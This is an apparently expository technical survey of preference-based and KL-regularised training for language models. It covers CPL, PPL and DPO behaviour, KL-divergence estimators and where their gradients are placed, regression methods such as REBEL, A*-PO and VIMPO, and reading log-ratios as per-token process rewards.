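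In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) extend the log-ratio version of CPL with labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Because each label applies to one segment rather than a pair, they compare the segment's summed log-ratio with the average over the data, and train the policy to put safe segments above that average and unsafe ones below it. They report higher rewards and better safety than earlier methods on control tasks with synthetic and human feedback.

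### An advantage used as a reward

If people compare behaviour by regret but a developer assumes they compare it by partial return, the "reward model" in ordinary RLHF learns an estimate of the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues ask what happens when a program then maximises the sum of these advantages over time.

A perfect estimate causes no problems. The ordinary optimal advantage is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others, so the highest possible total is zero, and only optimal behaviour achieves it. The discount factor no longer matters either, because the best immediate action is also the best in the long run.

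However, preferences between segments of equal length do not determine the overall level of the advantages, because adding the same number to every advantage leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. An error in this level is particularly harmful when an agent treats the estimates as rewards. In the task with the goal, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5, so stepping away and back earns 1, and the agent can collect an unlimited total by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the episode, even in tasks where the best policy would continue.

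Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of estimated advantages with one that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better. Adding comparisons that included steps after the end of an episode, where the reward is always zero, moved the highest estimate in each state closer to zero and reduced the problem.

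Agents also learned faster with the estimates as rewards than with the true reward, as one would expect from a reward shaped by V*. But this learning was unnecessary, because the action with the highest estimated advantage is already the best choice. CPL avoids the extra stage by fitting the policy directly. The level of its advantages is fixed because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

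The argument also suggests a new interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. Developers learn a score for a single reply and maximise it as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues say the partial-return model does not explain this choice. If people judge a reply by regret, the score is the optimal advantage of that reply, and maximising it one turn at a time is correct for the whole conversation. This holds only if judges consider how a reply affects later turns, which they may not do when they see a reply on its own.

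### Segments from imperfect policies

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL equates negative regret with the optimal advantage, even though the segments came from other policies. They define regret as V* − Q^π, where π is the policy that produced the segment, whereas CPL uses V* − Q*, which assumes that the optimal policy takes over after each action.

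The two differ by β times the expected KL divergence of π from π*, summed over later states. In the two-token example, the soft optimal advantage of a first A is 0.194. If the reference policy generates the second token, the average reward is 1, so negative regret by the 2025 definition is 1 − 1.240 = −0.240. The gap of 0.434 is the reference policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy after a first A.

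Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) records which policy produced each segment. It scores an action by its log-probability under the policy in training, minus an estimate of the KL divergence over the next few steps. If the policy that produced a segment is unknown, PPL assumes that this policy always takes the recorded actions.

Cho and colleagues built new MetaWorld datasets. Some used only policies with a 50% success rate, and others also included policies with a 20% success rate. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

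| Dataset | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success level, dense | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One success level, sparse | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two success levels, dense | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two success levels, sparse | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and beat P-IQL in 14. Treating the original policies as deterministic reduced performance slightly when the data had one success level but much more when they had two, which supports the claim that policy labels help when the data are mixed.

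However, PPL and CPL performed about equally on the datasets from the original CPL experiments. Those datasets leave out what happens after a robot succeeds, whereas the new ones include it. CPL's success rate at picking objects from a bin was about 76% on the old dense dataset and 23% on the new one with a single success level. Much of PPL's advantage may therefore come from handling the data after success better, rather than from correcting for different policies.

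The objection also depends on the definition of regret. Knox and colleagues define it as V* − Q*, so their version does equal the negative of the optimal advantage. A person who watches a whole segment sees the later mistakes, and the optimal advantages of the later actions already count them. The 2025 definition counts these mistakes again in the score of every earlier action. The experiments can't show which definition matches human judgement, because a trained SAC critic supplied the labels.

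### Why chosen responses become less likely

Developers often see the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall during DPO training, although one might expect the chosen responses to become more probable. The probabilities of the rejected responses fall further.

The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin. In the hand-worked example, the log-ratios were 3 and −2. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.474, although the chosen response would be about seven times less likely than under the reference.

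Rafailov and colleagues explain why the average log-ratio of the chosen responses should be expected to fall during training. Averaged over samples from the reference policy, β times the log-ratio equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero when training starts and negative once the two policies differ. Developers commonly create the reference by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses. To the extent that these responses resemble samples from the reference, their average log-ratio has to fall.

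Their experiment fits this explanation. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. With fine-tuning before DPO, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed no clear trend, and the log-ratios of chosen responses stayed above zero.

A falling probability is therefore not evidence of failure, but it means other responses are becoming more likely, and the loss doesn't control which ones. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect that DPO promotes behaviour absent from the training data. Variants such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO are designed to limit the fall, though Lambert considers the fall's practical effect poorly understood.

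### Beam search on a DPO model

For an optimal policy, searching for probable text is equivalent to the reward-based search described earlier. Rafailov and colleagues tested this idea on DPO models using beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step.

DPO models trained with three values of β summarised 256 held-out Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Beam search with five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, similar to published gains from search with a separately trained value function. More than five beams lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer.

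Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as overoptimisation of the learned objective. The growing length supports this, since preference-trained models often learn to favour long answers. The initial gain is weaker evidence, because beam search can also improve models without preference training. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that using the DPO model only to rank another model's candidates may reduce the problem.

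### What finite data leave open

The theoretical results assume unlimited comparisons that cover every response. Hejna and colleagues give an example where the comparisons don't, with a single state and three actions. The data compare only the first two actions, and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these data perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually chooses the action that was never compared.

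DPO has the same weakness. Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset compares only the first two, with judges evenly split. Moving the policy from the reference to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference would be 1.36, so the KL-regularised objective would fall by at least 1.36β unless the third response had a higher reward. The DPO loss misses this change because, although it is derived from that objective, it evaluates log-ratios only on responses in the dataset.

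Hejna and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the rejected segment less weight. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount then lowers the loss, which encourages the policy to stay with actions in the data.

Unanimous data cause a different problem. Most datasets contain one verdict per pair, so the best-fitting probability for each choice is 100%, which the logistic function reaches only at an infinite margin. If the model can fit every verdict, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio differences grow, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a log-ratio difference of 50. Lambert describes β as setting the KL distance in DPO, which is exact only when the data imply a finite reward difference for each pair. Otherwise the distance also depends on the learning rate and when training stops. A separate reward model can overfit in the same way, but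 its scores are finite when reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves.

### Preferences that fit neither model

The partial-return and regret models both assume that each segment has a single score and that differences in score determine the choice probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so DPO would keep their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy.

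Disagreement between people is a more common problem. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The fitted score difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the same as if every judge had a mild preference for short answers. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(4.05), or about 58. If the reference policy wrote short and long answers equally often, the optimal policy would write short ones 98% of the time.

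Lambert notes that in most popular preference datasets a strong language model, rather than a person, picks the better answer, and that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. If a policy fits these choices perfectly, its log-ratios measure advantage by the judge's standards, including its biases.

### DPO and online training

Online methods generate and score new responses during training, so they can correct a policy that drifts towards responses outside the original data. Lambert gives this as the main proposed reason why reinforcement learning may reach higher performance than DPO, and gives the falling probabilities of chosen responses as another possible cause. Online versions of DPO sample pairs from the current model and obtain new preferences for them. In the robot experiments of Cho and colleagues, an online version of PPL performed about as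 well as PEBBLE, which learns a reward model, while using 8.8% as many parameters.

Lambert still recommends that most developers start with DPO or a similar method on synthetic preferences, and considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Opinions on the best data have changed. Work around Tülu 3 in late 2024 suggested that some of the responses should come from the model being trained, so that the loss applies to text the model would write. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were instead trained on chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses. With such data, the loss never evaluates the log-ratios of the trained model's own responses, so the accuracy of those log-ratios depends on how well the model generalises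 from other models' text.

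## Training on rewards: KL estimators and regression on the log-ratio

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If a program can score any response, for example by checking a mathematical answer, a developer can instead optimise the KL-regularised objective on responses that the model generates during training. One approach is a policy gradient, which makes responses more probable in proportion to their reward minus an estimated penalty. The other is regression, which adjusts the policy until β times the log-ratio of each response equals its reward minus the value of the prompt. Both lead to the same optimal policy if done exactly. Several common implementations have a different optimum, where the log-ratios do not equal soft optimal advantages.

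### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. The usual estimators go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token sampled from the policy, let w = π_ref(a|s)/π_θ(a|s). Then

K1 = −log w
K2 = ½(log w)²
K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the token's log-ratio, so its average under the policy is the KL divergence by definition. K3 adds w − 1 to K1, where w = π_ref/π_θ. The average of w under π_θ is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1, so the added term averages to zero. K3 therefore has the same average as K1, but unlike K1 it is never negative. K2 has a slightly different average.

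For the policy that goes left with probability 0.8, with a fair coin flip as the reference, K1 is 0.470 for left and −0.916 for right, while K3 is 0.095 and 0.584. K1 and K3 both average 0.193, the true KL divergence, and K2 averages 0.172. K3 is much less noisy than K1, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.55. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that an average of K1 over samples can even be negative.

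K3 loses this advantage when the policy moves far from the reference. If the policy goes left 99% of the time, K3 is 45 on the rare sample that goes right. Its standard deviation is then 4.5, about ten times that of K1.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

The policy affects the KL divergence in two ways. It determines the log-ratio of each token, and it determines how often each token appears in the samples. For an unbiased estimator K, the gradient therefore has two terms:

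∇KL = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π_θ]

Adding K to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling. Subtracting βK from the reward gives only the second term, through the policy gradient.

For K1, the first term is the average of ∇log π_θ, which is zero, so putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. The second term is the whole gradient, so K1 should go in the reward. For K3, the first term is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), and neither term alone gives the correct gradient.

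In the example, let the policy's only parameter be the logit for left minus the logit for right. The true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to this parameter is 0.222, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers the parameter and moves the policy back towards the coin flip.

| Placement | Gradient from a left sample | Gradient from a right sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
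| K1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The policy already goes right too rarely, but K3 is larger for right than for left, so the penalty makes right even rarer. K3 measures how far a token's probability has moved in either direction, so using it as a reward penalty discourages tokens that have already become unlikely. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient of 0.222, with 0.300 from the loss and −0.078 from the reward.

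Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace such errors to several open-source training projects and to the published pseudocode of GRPO, which puts K3 in the loss. They note that K1 + λ(w − 1) is an unbiased estimator for every λ, but that its gradient in the loss is λ times the gradient of the forward KL. All of the regularisation in GRPO's penalty therefore comes from the w − 1 term, which was added to reduce noise. K2 is a biased estimator, but its gradient in the loss is correct for a single decision.

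With fresh samples and a single decision, using K3 in the loss leads to the optimum of the forward penalty, β π_ref/(Λ − r). Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small simulation. At this optimum, the reward is linear in π_ref/π instead of the log-ratio. Suppose the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and β = 0.1. Then β times the log-ratio is 0.221 for a correct answer and −0.231 for a wrong one. The difference is 0.45, less than half the reward difference of 1. Even perfect training with this penalty would therefore not make β times the log-ratio equal the soft optimal advantage.

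### Penalties for later tokens

A program can also omit part of the gradient when it adds up separate penalties for each token. An early token affects which states the policy visits later, and so how large the later penalties are. The correct gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses gives each token the log-ratios of all tokens from that point on:

E[ Σₜ (Σ_{u≥t} log-ratio_u) ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

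A token-level loss keeps only the term u = t. In the two-token example with β = 1, the policy still follows a first A with another A 88% of the time. But the first-token update now uses an average reward of 1.762 after A and 1 after B, omitting the 0.328 penalty for the second token after A. Training therefore settles at a probability of 0.682 for a first A, compared with 0.607 at the true optimum. The log-ratios after training equal the final policy's ordinary advantages plus a constant for each state, rather than the soft optimal advantages.

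In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) nevertheless recommend token-level penalties for long reasoning. With a penalty on the whole response, each token is penalised for the divergence of everything that follows, which they find unhelpful when responses are long and rewards reliable. Their method computes the penalty exactly for the most probable tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. It also replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the trained model's parameters. Adding both changes to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answers questions with a search engine, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. The moving reference may account for much of this improvement, but it also makes the log-ratios mostly reflect recent training.

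### Four placements in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the four placements in the table by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, sampled five responses per problem and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. They tested the stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over 32 attempts per question and three random seeds.

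K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1. For Qwen it was stable at β = 0.05 but not at β = 1. Where training was stable, Qwen scored about the same as with no penalty, as expected from a penalty whose gradient averages to zero. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

Of these two, K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain in accuracy was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions. Llama's gains were 15.9% and 3.7%.

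Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the unbiased gradient. In a shorter comparison at β = 0.1, adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss, which supports this explanation. But the same β doesn't make the forward and reverse penalties equally strong, and a smaller β improved results in both stable configurations, so some of the gain might come from a weaker effective penalty. A comparison at equal divergence from the reference would help separate the two explanations. The result doesn't settle the disagreement with Zhang and Ba, whose argument is about much longer chains of reasoning.

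### Samples from an older policy

Large training systems often update the model on responses from an earlier version of it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) works out the weights that such samples need. If π_old generated the data, each token's penalty must be multiplied by ρ = π_θ/π_old to correct for how often the current policy would choose that token. GRPO applies this ratio to its reward term but omits it from the K3 penalty.

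The correction uses ρK3 in the loss. Differentiating the product gives

∇(ρK3) = ρ(∇K3 + K3 ∇log π_θ)

which contains both terms of the correct gradient. The factor matters even when the two policies are identical, because ρ is then 1 but its gradient is not zero. In the left-or-right example, it changes the average gradient from 0.300 to 0.222.

The right weight also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. When π_old is the reference, the penalty multiplies ∇log π_θ by βρ log ρ for reverse KL and by β(ρ − 1) for forward KL. At ρ = 1.1 the two weights are nearly the same, 0.105β and 0.1β, but at ρ = 5 they are 8.0β and 4β.

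The method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, an open-source variant of GRPO, on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, it scored 52% on AIME 2025, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. These gains can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone, because the method also limits the importance weights and periodically updates the reference policy.

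This correction is exact for the penalty at each token but not for a whole response, which requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each ratio is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, so a few samples can dominate the gradient. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four placements is unbiased on old data, so they tested them using responses from a model up to 20 updates behind the one being trained. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

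### Keeping or dropping the penalty

DAPO has no reference penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, its developers left it out to let the model explore further from its starting point and to save memory. *VIMPO* describes switching off the penalty as common practice in training on verifiable rewards, and its own GRPO baselines also run without it. The training library Prime-RL also appears to have removed its KL loss.

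The KL penalty helps protect against errors in a reward model. This matters less with verifiable rewards, because a check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs or outputs of code, and found that training on fresh samples worked best with no penalty. Their results on old data favour keeping the penalty, though they cite evidence that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the gap.

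Another option is to penalise distance only from the policy that generated the latest data. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a smooth penalty on the change in each sampled token's probability. They argue that ratios are misleading for rare tokens, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is a hundredfold change but shifts very little total probability. Like clipping, their penalty controls individual updates but does not keep the model near its starting point.

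Developers who want to read log-ratios as advantages have a separate reason to keep the KL penalty, because the identity holds only with a fixed reference policy and a positive β.

### Path consistency and the link to policy gradients

Regression starts from the earlier result that, with deterministic transitions and no discounting, the optimal policy and its soft value satisfy

β Σ log(π/π_ref) = Σ r + V(last state) − V(first state)

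along every segment of every trajectory. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived the entropy-bonus version and turned it into a training method, path consistency learning. The program trains a policy and a value function together to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. Because the equation holds along any path, the data can come from old policies or other sources. The method outperformed strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks.

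*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) recalls that the converse also holds. Any policy and value function that satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action are optimal. To see this with a KL penalty, rearrange the equation to

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β)

The probabilities add up to 1 only if V(s) satisfies the soft Bellman recursion. According to the 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, soft Q-learning is the special case in which every segment has one step. Trust-PCL, a 2018 successor, replaced the entropy bonus with relative entropy to improve stability.

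Also in 2017, John Schulman, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel showed that soft Q-learning and regularised policy gradients are equivalent when the data come from the current policy. Consider a single decision and write the action value as V + βℓ, where ℓ is the log-ratio. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(V + βℓ − r)². Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of this error with respect to the policy is

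β E[(βℓ − r + V) ∇log π_θ] = −β ∇J

where J is the KL-regularised objective. V has no effect on the average, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero. A step that reduces the squared error is therefore a policy-gradient step multiplied by β, with V as the baseline.

Zhang shows that when another policy generated the samples, the policy gradient weights each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, while the regression gradient doesn't. Regression can therefore use old data without importance weights, but for whole responses it needs the value of each prompt or some way to eliminate that value.

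### Cancelling or estimating the value

REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, eliminates the value by comparing two responses to the same prompt. It fits

β(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

by least squares. The value cancels as in DPO, but the target is a known difference in reward instead of someone's choice. At β = 0.1, a correct answer with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0 should have log-ratios that differ by exactly 10, so there is no incentive to widen the margin indefinitely. REBEL takes log-ratios against the latest policy, so each round is a step of policy improvement. Its main cost is memory, because each update processes two responses together.

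A*-PO estimates the value instead. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the fact that the soft value of a prompt is an average over the reference policy, which doesn't change during training. Before training, the program samples N responses to each prompt from the reference and computes

V̂ = β log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) )

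It then samples one response per prompt from the current policy and reduces the squared difference between βℓ and r − V̂.

Suppose the reference produces four responses to a question, two of them correct, and β = 0.5. The average of exp(r/β) is (7.389 + 7.389 + 1 + 1)/4 = 4.195, so V̂ = 0.5 × log 4.195 = 0.717. The estimated advantage is 0.283 for a correct answer and −0.717 for a wrong one. To match these advantages, training must multiply the probability of each correct answer by 1.76 and that of each wrong answer by 0.24. If the reference is right half the time, the new policy is right 88% of the time.

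Four samples are much less informative when β is small. At β = 0.001, the estimate is 0.9993 with two correct answers, 0.9986 with one and 0 with none, so it depends almost entirely on whether any answer is correct. Brantley and colleagues therefore use β = 0.5 to estimate the value and β = 0.001 in the regression, with eight samples per prompt.

These two settings are not exactly consistent. With a value of 0.717 and β = 0.001, the regression target for a correct answer is a log-ratio of 283, which would require a probability far above 1. But if the samples come from the current policy, V̂ acts only as a baseline and does not bias the first update. In practice, A*-PO is close to an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient with a baseline computed in advance. The inconsistency matters more if the program makes many updates on the same samples.

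The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on MATH. Memory is the peak share of GPU memory used, and the last two columns give percentage accuracy on mathematics tests.

| Method | Training hours | Memory | KL from base | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 62.8 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2 | 55.9 |
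| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6 | 56.9 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2 | 56.3 |

A*-PO was almost twice as fast as GRPO, even counting the time for the reference samples, and stayed closest to the base model. It was about as accurate as the other methods. On smaller models, it used about a third less memory than REBEL but hardly less than GRPO. GRPO had only two responses per prompt in this comparison. If both are right or both are wrong, they have the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them, so it might have done better with larger groups.

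With responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory. A*-PO, PPO and GRPO averaged 21.6%, 21.5% and 21.0% on four competition tests. PPO found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts 55.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO.

Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO finds a nearly optimal policy without special exploration, provided the reference policy has at least some minimum chance of solving each problem. This assumption is less likely to hold for hard problems. If the reference policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight samples will be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the program can then discard the problem.

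### Soft Policy Optimization

Path consistency learning needs a separate value function for partial responses. *Soft Policy Optimization* builds one from the policy:

Q_t = V̂ + Σ_{u≤t} β log(π_θ(a_u|s_u)/π_ref(a_u|s_u))

The formula applies the relation between log-ratios and soft values to a policy that is still in training. The resulting values satisfy the soft Bellman recursion between tokens because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Only at the end of the response can there be an inconsistency, between the final Q and the observed reward, so training moves that Q towards the reward.

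The experiments used programming problems, with a reward of 0 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. β was 1/log(100,000), or about 0.087. If the reference policy solves a problem 2% of the time, the soft value is −0.34, and a correct solution's log-ratios should add up to 3.91, which makes it about 50 times as likely as under the reference. V̂ was estimated from 800 reference samples per problem, a hundred times as many as in the A*-PO experiments.

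*Soft Policy Optimization* compared its method with PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same β. With the new method, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose throughout training, while with PPO it fell somewhat. On a single attempt, PPO solved 8.4% of problems and the new method solved 6.0% when trained on newly generated data. Mixing in equal amounts of older data, including human solutions and samples from a larger model, raised the new method's score to 6.3%. Both methods optimise the same KL-regularised objective, so the different trade-off between accuracy and variety must come from training.

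The new method was also 85% faster, mainly because it needed to send updated parameters less often to the machines generating responses. In shorter tests, a squared error loss improved performance faster than the cross-entropy loss used in the main runs. Adding separate value estimates at tokens where the chance of success changed sharply also helped.

### VIMPO's centred log-ratios

VIMPO uses the average reward of a group of responses as its starting value, so it needs no samples from the reference. For each response it fits

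Σₜ β[log-ratioₜ − KL(π_θ‖π_ref)ₜ] = R − R̄

where R̄ is the group's average reward. Subtracting the KL divergence at each token makes the bracket average to zero under the current policy, as R − R̄ does.

*VIMPO* uses ordinary values, which leave out future penalties, so it doesn't need to estimate them, but this changes the solution. In the two-token example, the equation holds exactly when the policy starts with A with probability 0.682, the same result as with token-level penalties. For AA, the centred log-ratios sum to 0.243 + 0.238 = 0.48, which equals the reward of 2 minus the average of 1.52. The centred log-ratio of each token is then the policy's ordinary advantage. As β approaches zero, the omitted penalties matter less.

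VIMPO also uses the centred log-ratios as advantages in a PPO-style update. Rewards directly affect the policy only through the regression, while the PPO step reinforces changes the policy has already made. In the experiments, the PPO step sped up learning but moved the policy further from the reference.

After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39.5% on four tests with VIMPO and 37.4% with GRPO, up from 21.1% before training. With a quarter of the rewards reversed at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO 32.2% after 200 steps. Each result comes from a single random seed. VIMPO computes the exact KL divergence at every token, which requires both models' probabilities for the full vocabulary.

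### KLPO and stale samplers

KLPO (KL-regularised policy optimisation) computes log-ratios relative to the policy that generated the data, called the sampler. Zhang designed it for agents whose episodes can last minutes, so responses come from checkpoints several updates old. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities in the log-ratio accounts for this delay and for numerical differences between the generation and training software.

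When this approach is applied to whole responses, it still needs a value for every prompt and every version of the sampler. A single response isn't enough to estimate that value, because the formula β log exp(R/β) then returns the reward R itself, so the estimated advantage is always zero.

The token-level version avoids this problem. Its target for each token is one step of improvement on the sampler, and the missing constant is the KL divergence from the sampler to the trained policy. The sampler's advantages are unknown, but Zhang proves that the final reward can replace them if the update for each token is

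(R − β log(π_θ(a|s)/μ(a|s))) × (∇log π_θ(a|s) − E_{v∼μ}[∇log π_θ(v|s)])

Here μ is the sampler and v is a token drawn from it. Subtracting the average gradient makes the second factor average to zero under the sampler, so the unknown state value doesn't affect the average update. Randomness in later tokens or tool outputs makes R noisier but doesn't bias the update. The log-ratio in the first factor weakens the update as the policy approaches the target.

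Training therefore needs only one response per prompt and no value network. Computing the average in the second factor requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which take a lot of space to store. Estimating the average from a few extra tokens drawn from the sampler at each step gives the right gradient on average, while less demanding approximations introduce bias. When a batch contains data from several samplers, each implies a different target, and the policy ends up at a compromise between them. Zhang gives proofs but leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

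### Costs and assumptions compared

| Method | Where the value comes from | Data needed during training | Log-ratio against |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Cancels between two responses | Pairs of responses | The latest policy |
| A*-PO | Samples from the reference before training | One new response per prompt | The original model |
| Soft Policy Optimization | Samples from the reference before training | New or old responses | The original model |
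| VIMPO | Average reward of a group | Groups of eight in the experiments | The original model |
| KLPO, token-level | KL divergence from the sampler | One response per prompt | The sampler |

The choice of method depends partly on when each one generates its samples. A*-PO and *Soft Policy Optimization* sample from the reference policy before training, and can reuse those samples as long as the prompts and the reference stay the same. REBEL and VIMPO generate several responses to each prompt during training, which takes a lot of compute when agent episodes are long.

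Of the regression methods here, only A*-PO and *Soft Policy Optimization* have exact solutions in which log-ratios against the original model equal soft optimal advantages. VIMPO's solution gives ordinary advantages after centring. With REBEL and KLPO, as with mirror descent, the log-ratio to the original model combines many improvement steps.

A*-PO and *Soft Policy Optimization* both assume deterministic transitions, so with unpredictable tools they would credit the policy for luck. KLPO's token-level update remains correct in that setting.

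## Reading a trained model's log-ratios as scores for single steps

If the identity held exactly, running a trained model and its reference over a text would give a score for every token, with no further training. Developers otherwise get such scores from a process reward model, which usually learns from a label for every step. An outcome reward model is easier to train but scores only complete responses.

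Reading log-ratios in this way assumes that training came close to the optimum, that the reference policy is the one used in training, and that the training reward measures success at the task at hand. It also requires a sensible way to combine token scores into a score for a whole step or attempt. Released models are unlikely to meet all these conditions exactly, so users need to know how informative the scores are when the conditions hold only roughly.

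### Two false claims in a summary

Rafailov and colleagues gave an early example using a DPO model that summarises Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asks whether to negotiate a job offer. A correct summary says that the writer named a range of 38k to 45k, received an offer of 38k and thinks the job is a great entry-level position. They changed the offer in the summary to 250k and the position to a management one, then coloured each token by its log-ratio.

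The false tokens stood out, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. An advantage should behave this way, because it scores each token given the text before it.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies. A few hand-picked examples can't show how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct token.

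### Step scores from whole-answer labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a model specifically to produce such scores. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference, and train the other on solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect. The reward r of a solution is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. With a cross-entropy loss, for example, the model estimates the probability that a solution is correct as σ(r), where σ is the logistic function. After training, the score of a step is β times the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in that step. They call the result an implicit process reward model.

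By their theorem, the running total of these scores is the soft value of the partial solution when the reward is the model's own score r. This holds for any two language models, trained or not, so whether the scores track correctness depends on the training.

Correct solutions to easy problems can score only slightly above zero, as with soft optimal advantages. If the reference policy solves a problem 90% of the time, the model can assign a typical correct solution at most about a 50.1% probability of being correct at β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments.

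Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. To test it as a scorer, they had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in a test set from MATH, and selected the solution with the highest minimum step score. Without selection, the three models averaged 39.1% accuracy. The table shows their average accuracy with selection, and the accuracy of each trained scorer when it solved the problems itself. KTO and NCA are two other losses from preference learning.

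| Training loss | Accuracy when selecting solutions | Accuracy when writing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (log-probabilities of the original model) | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
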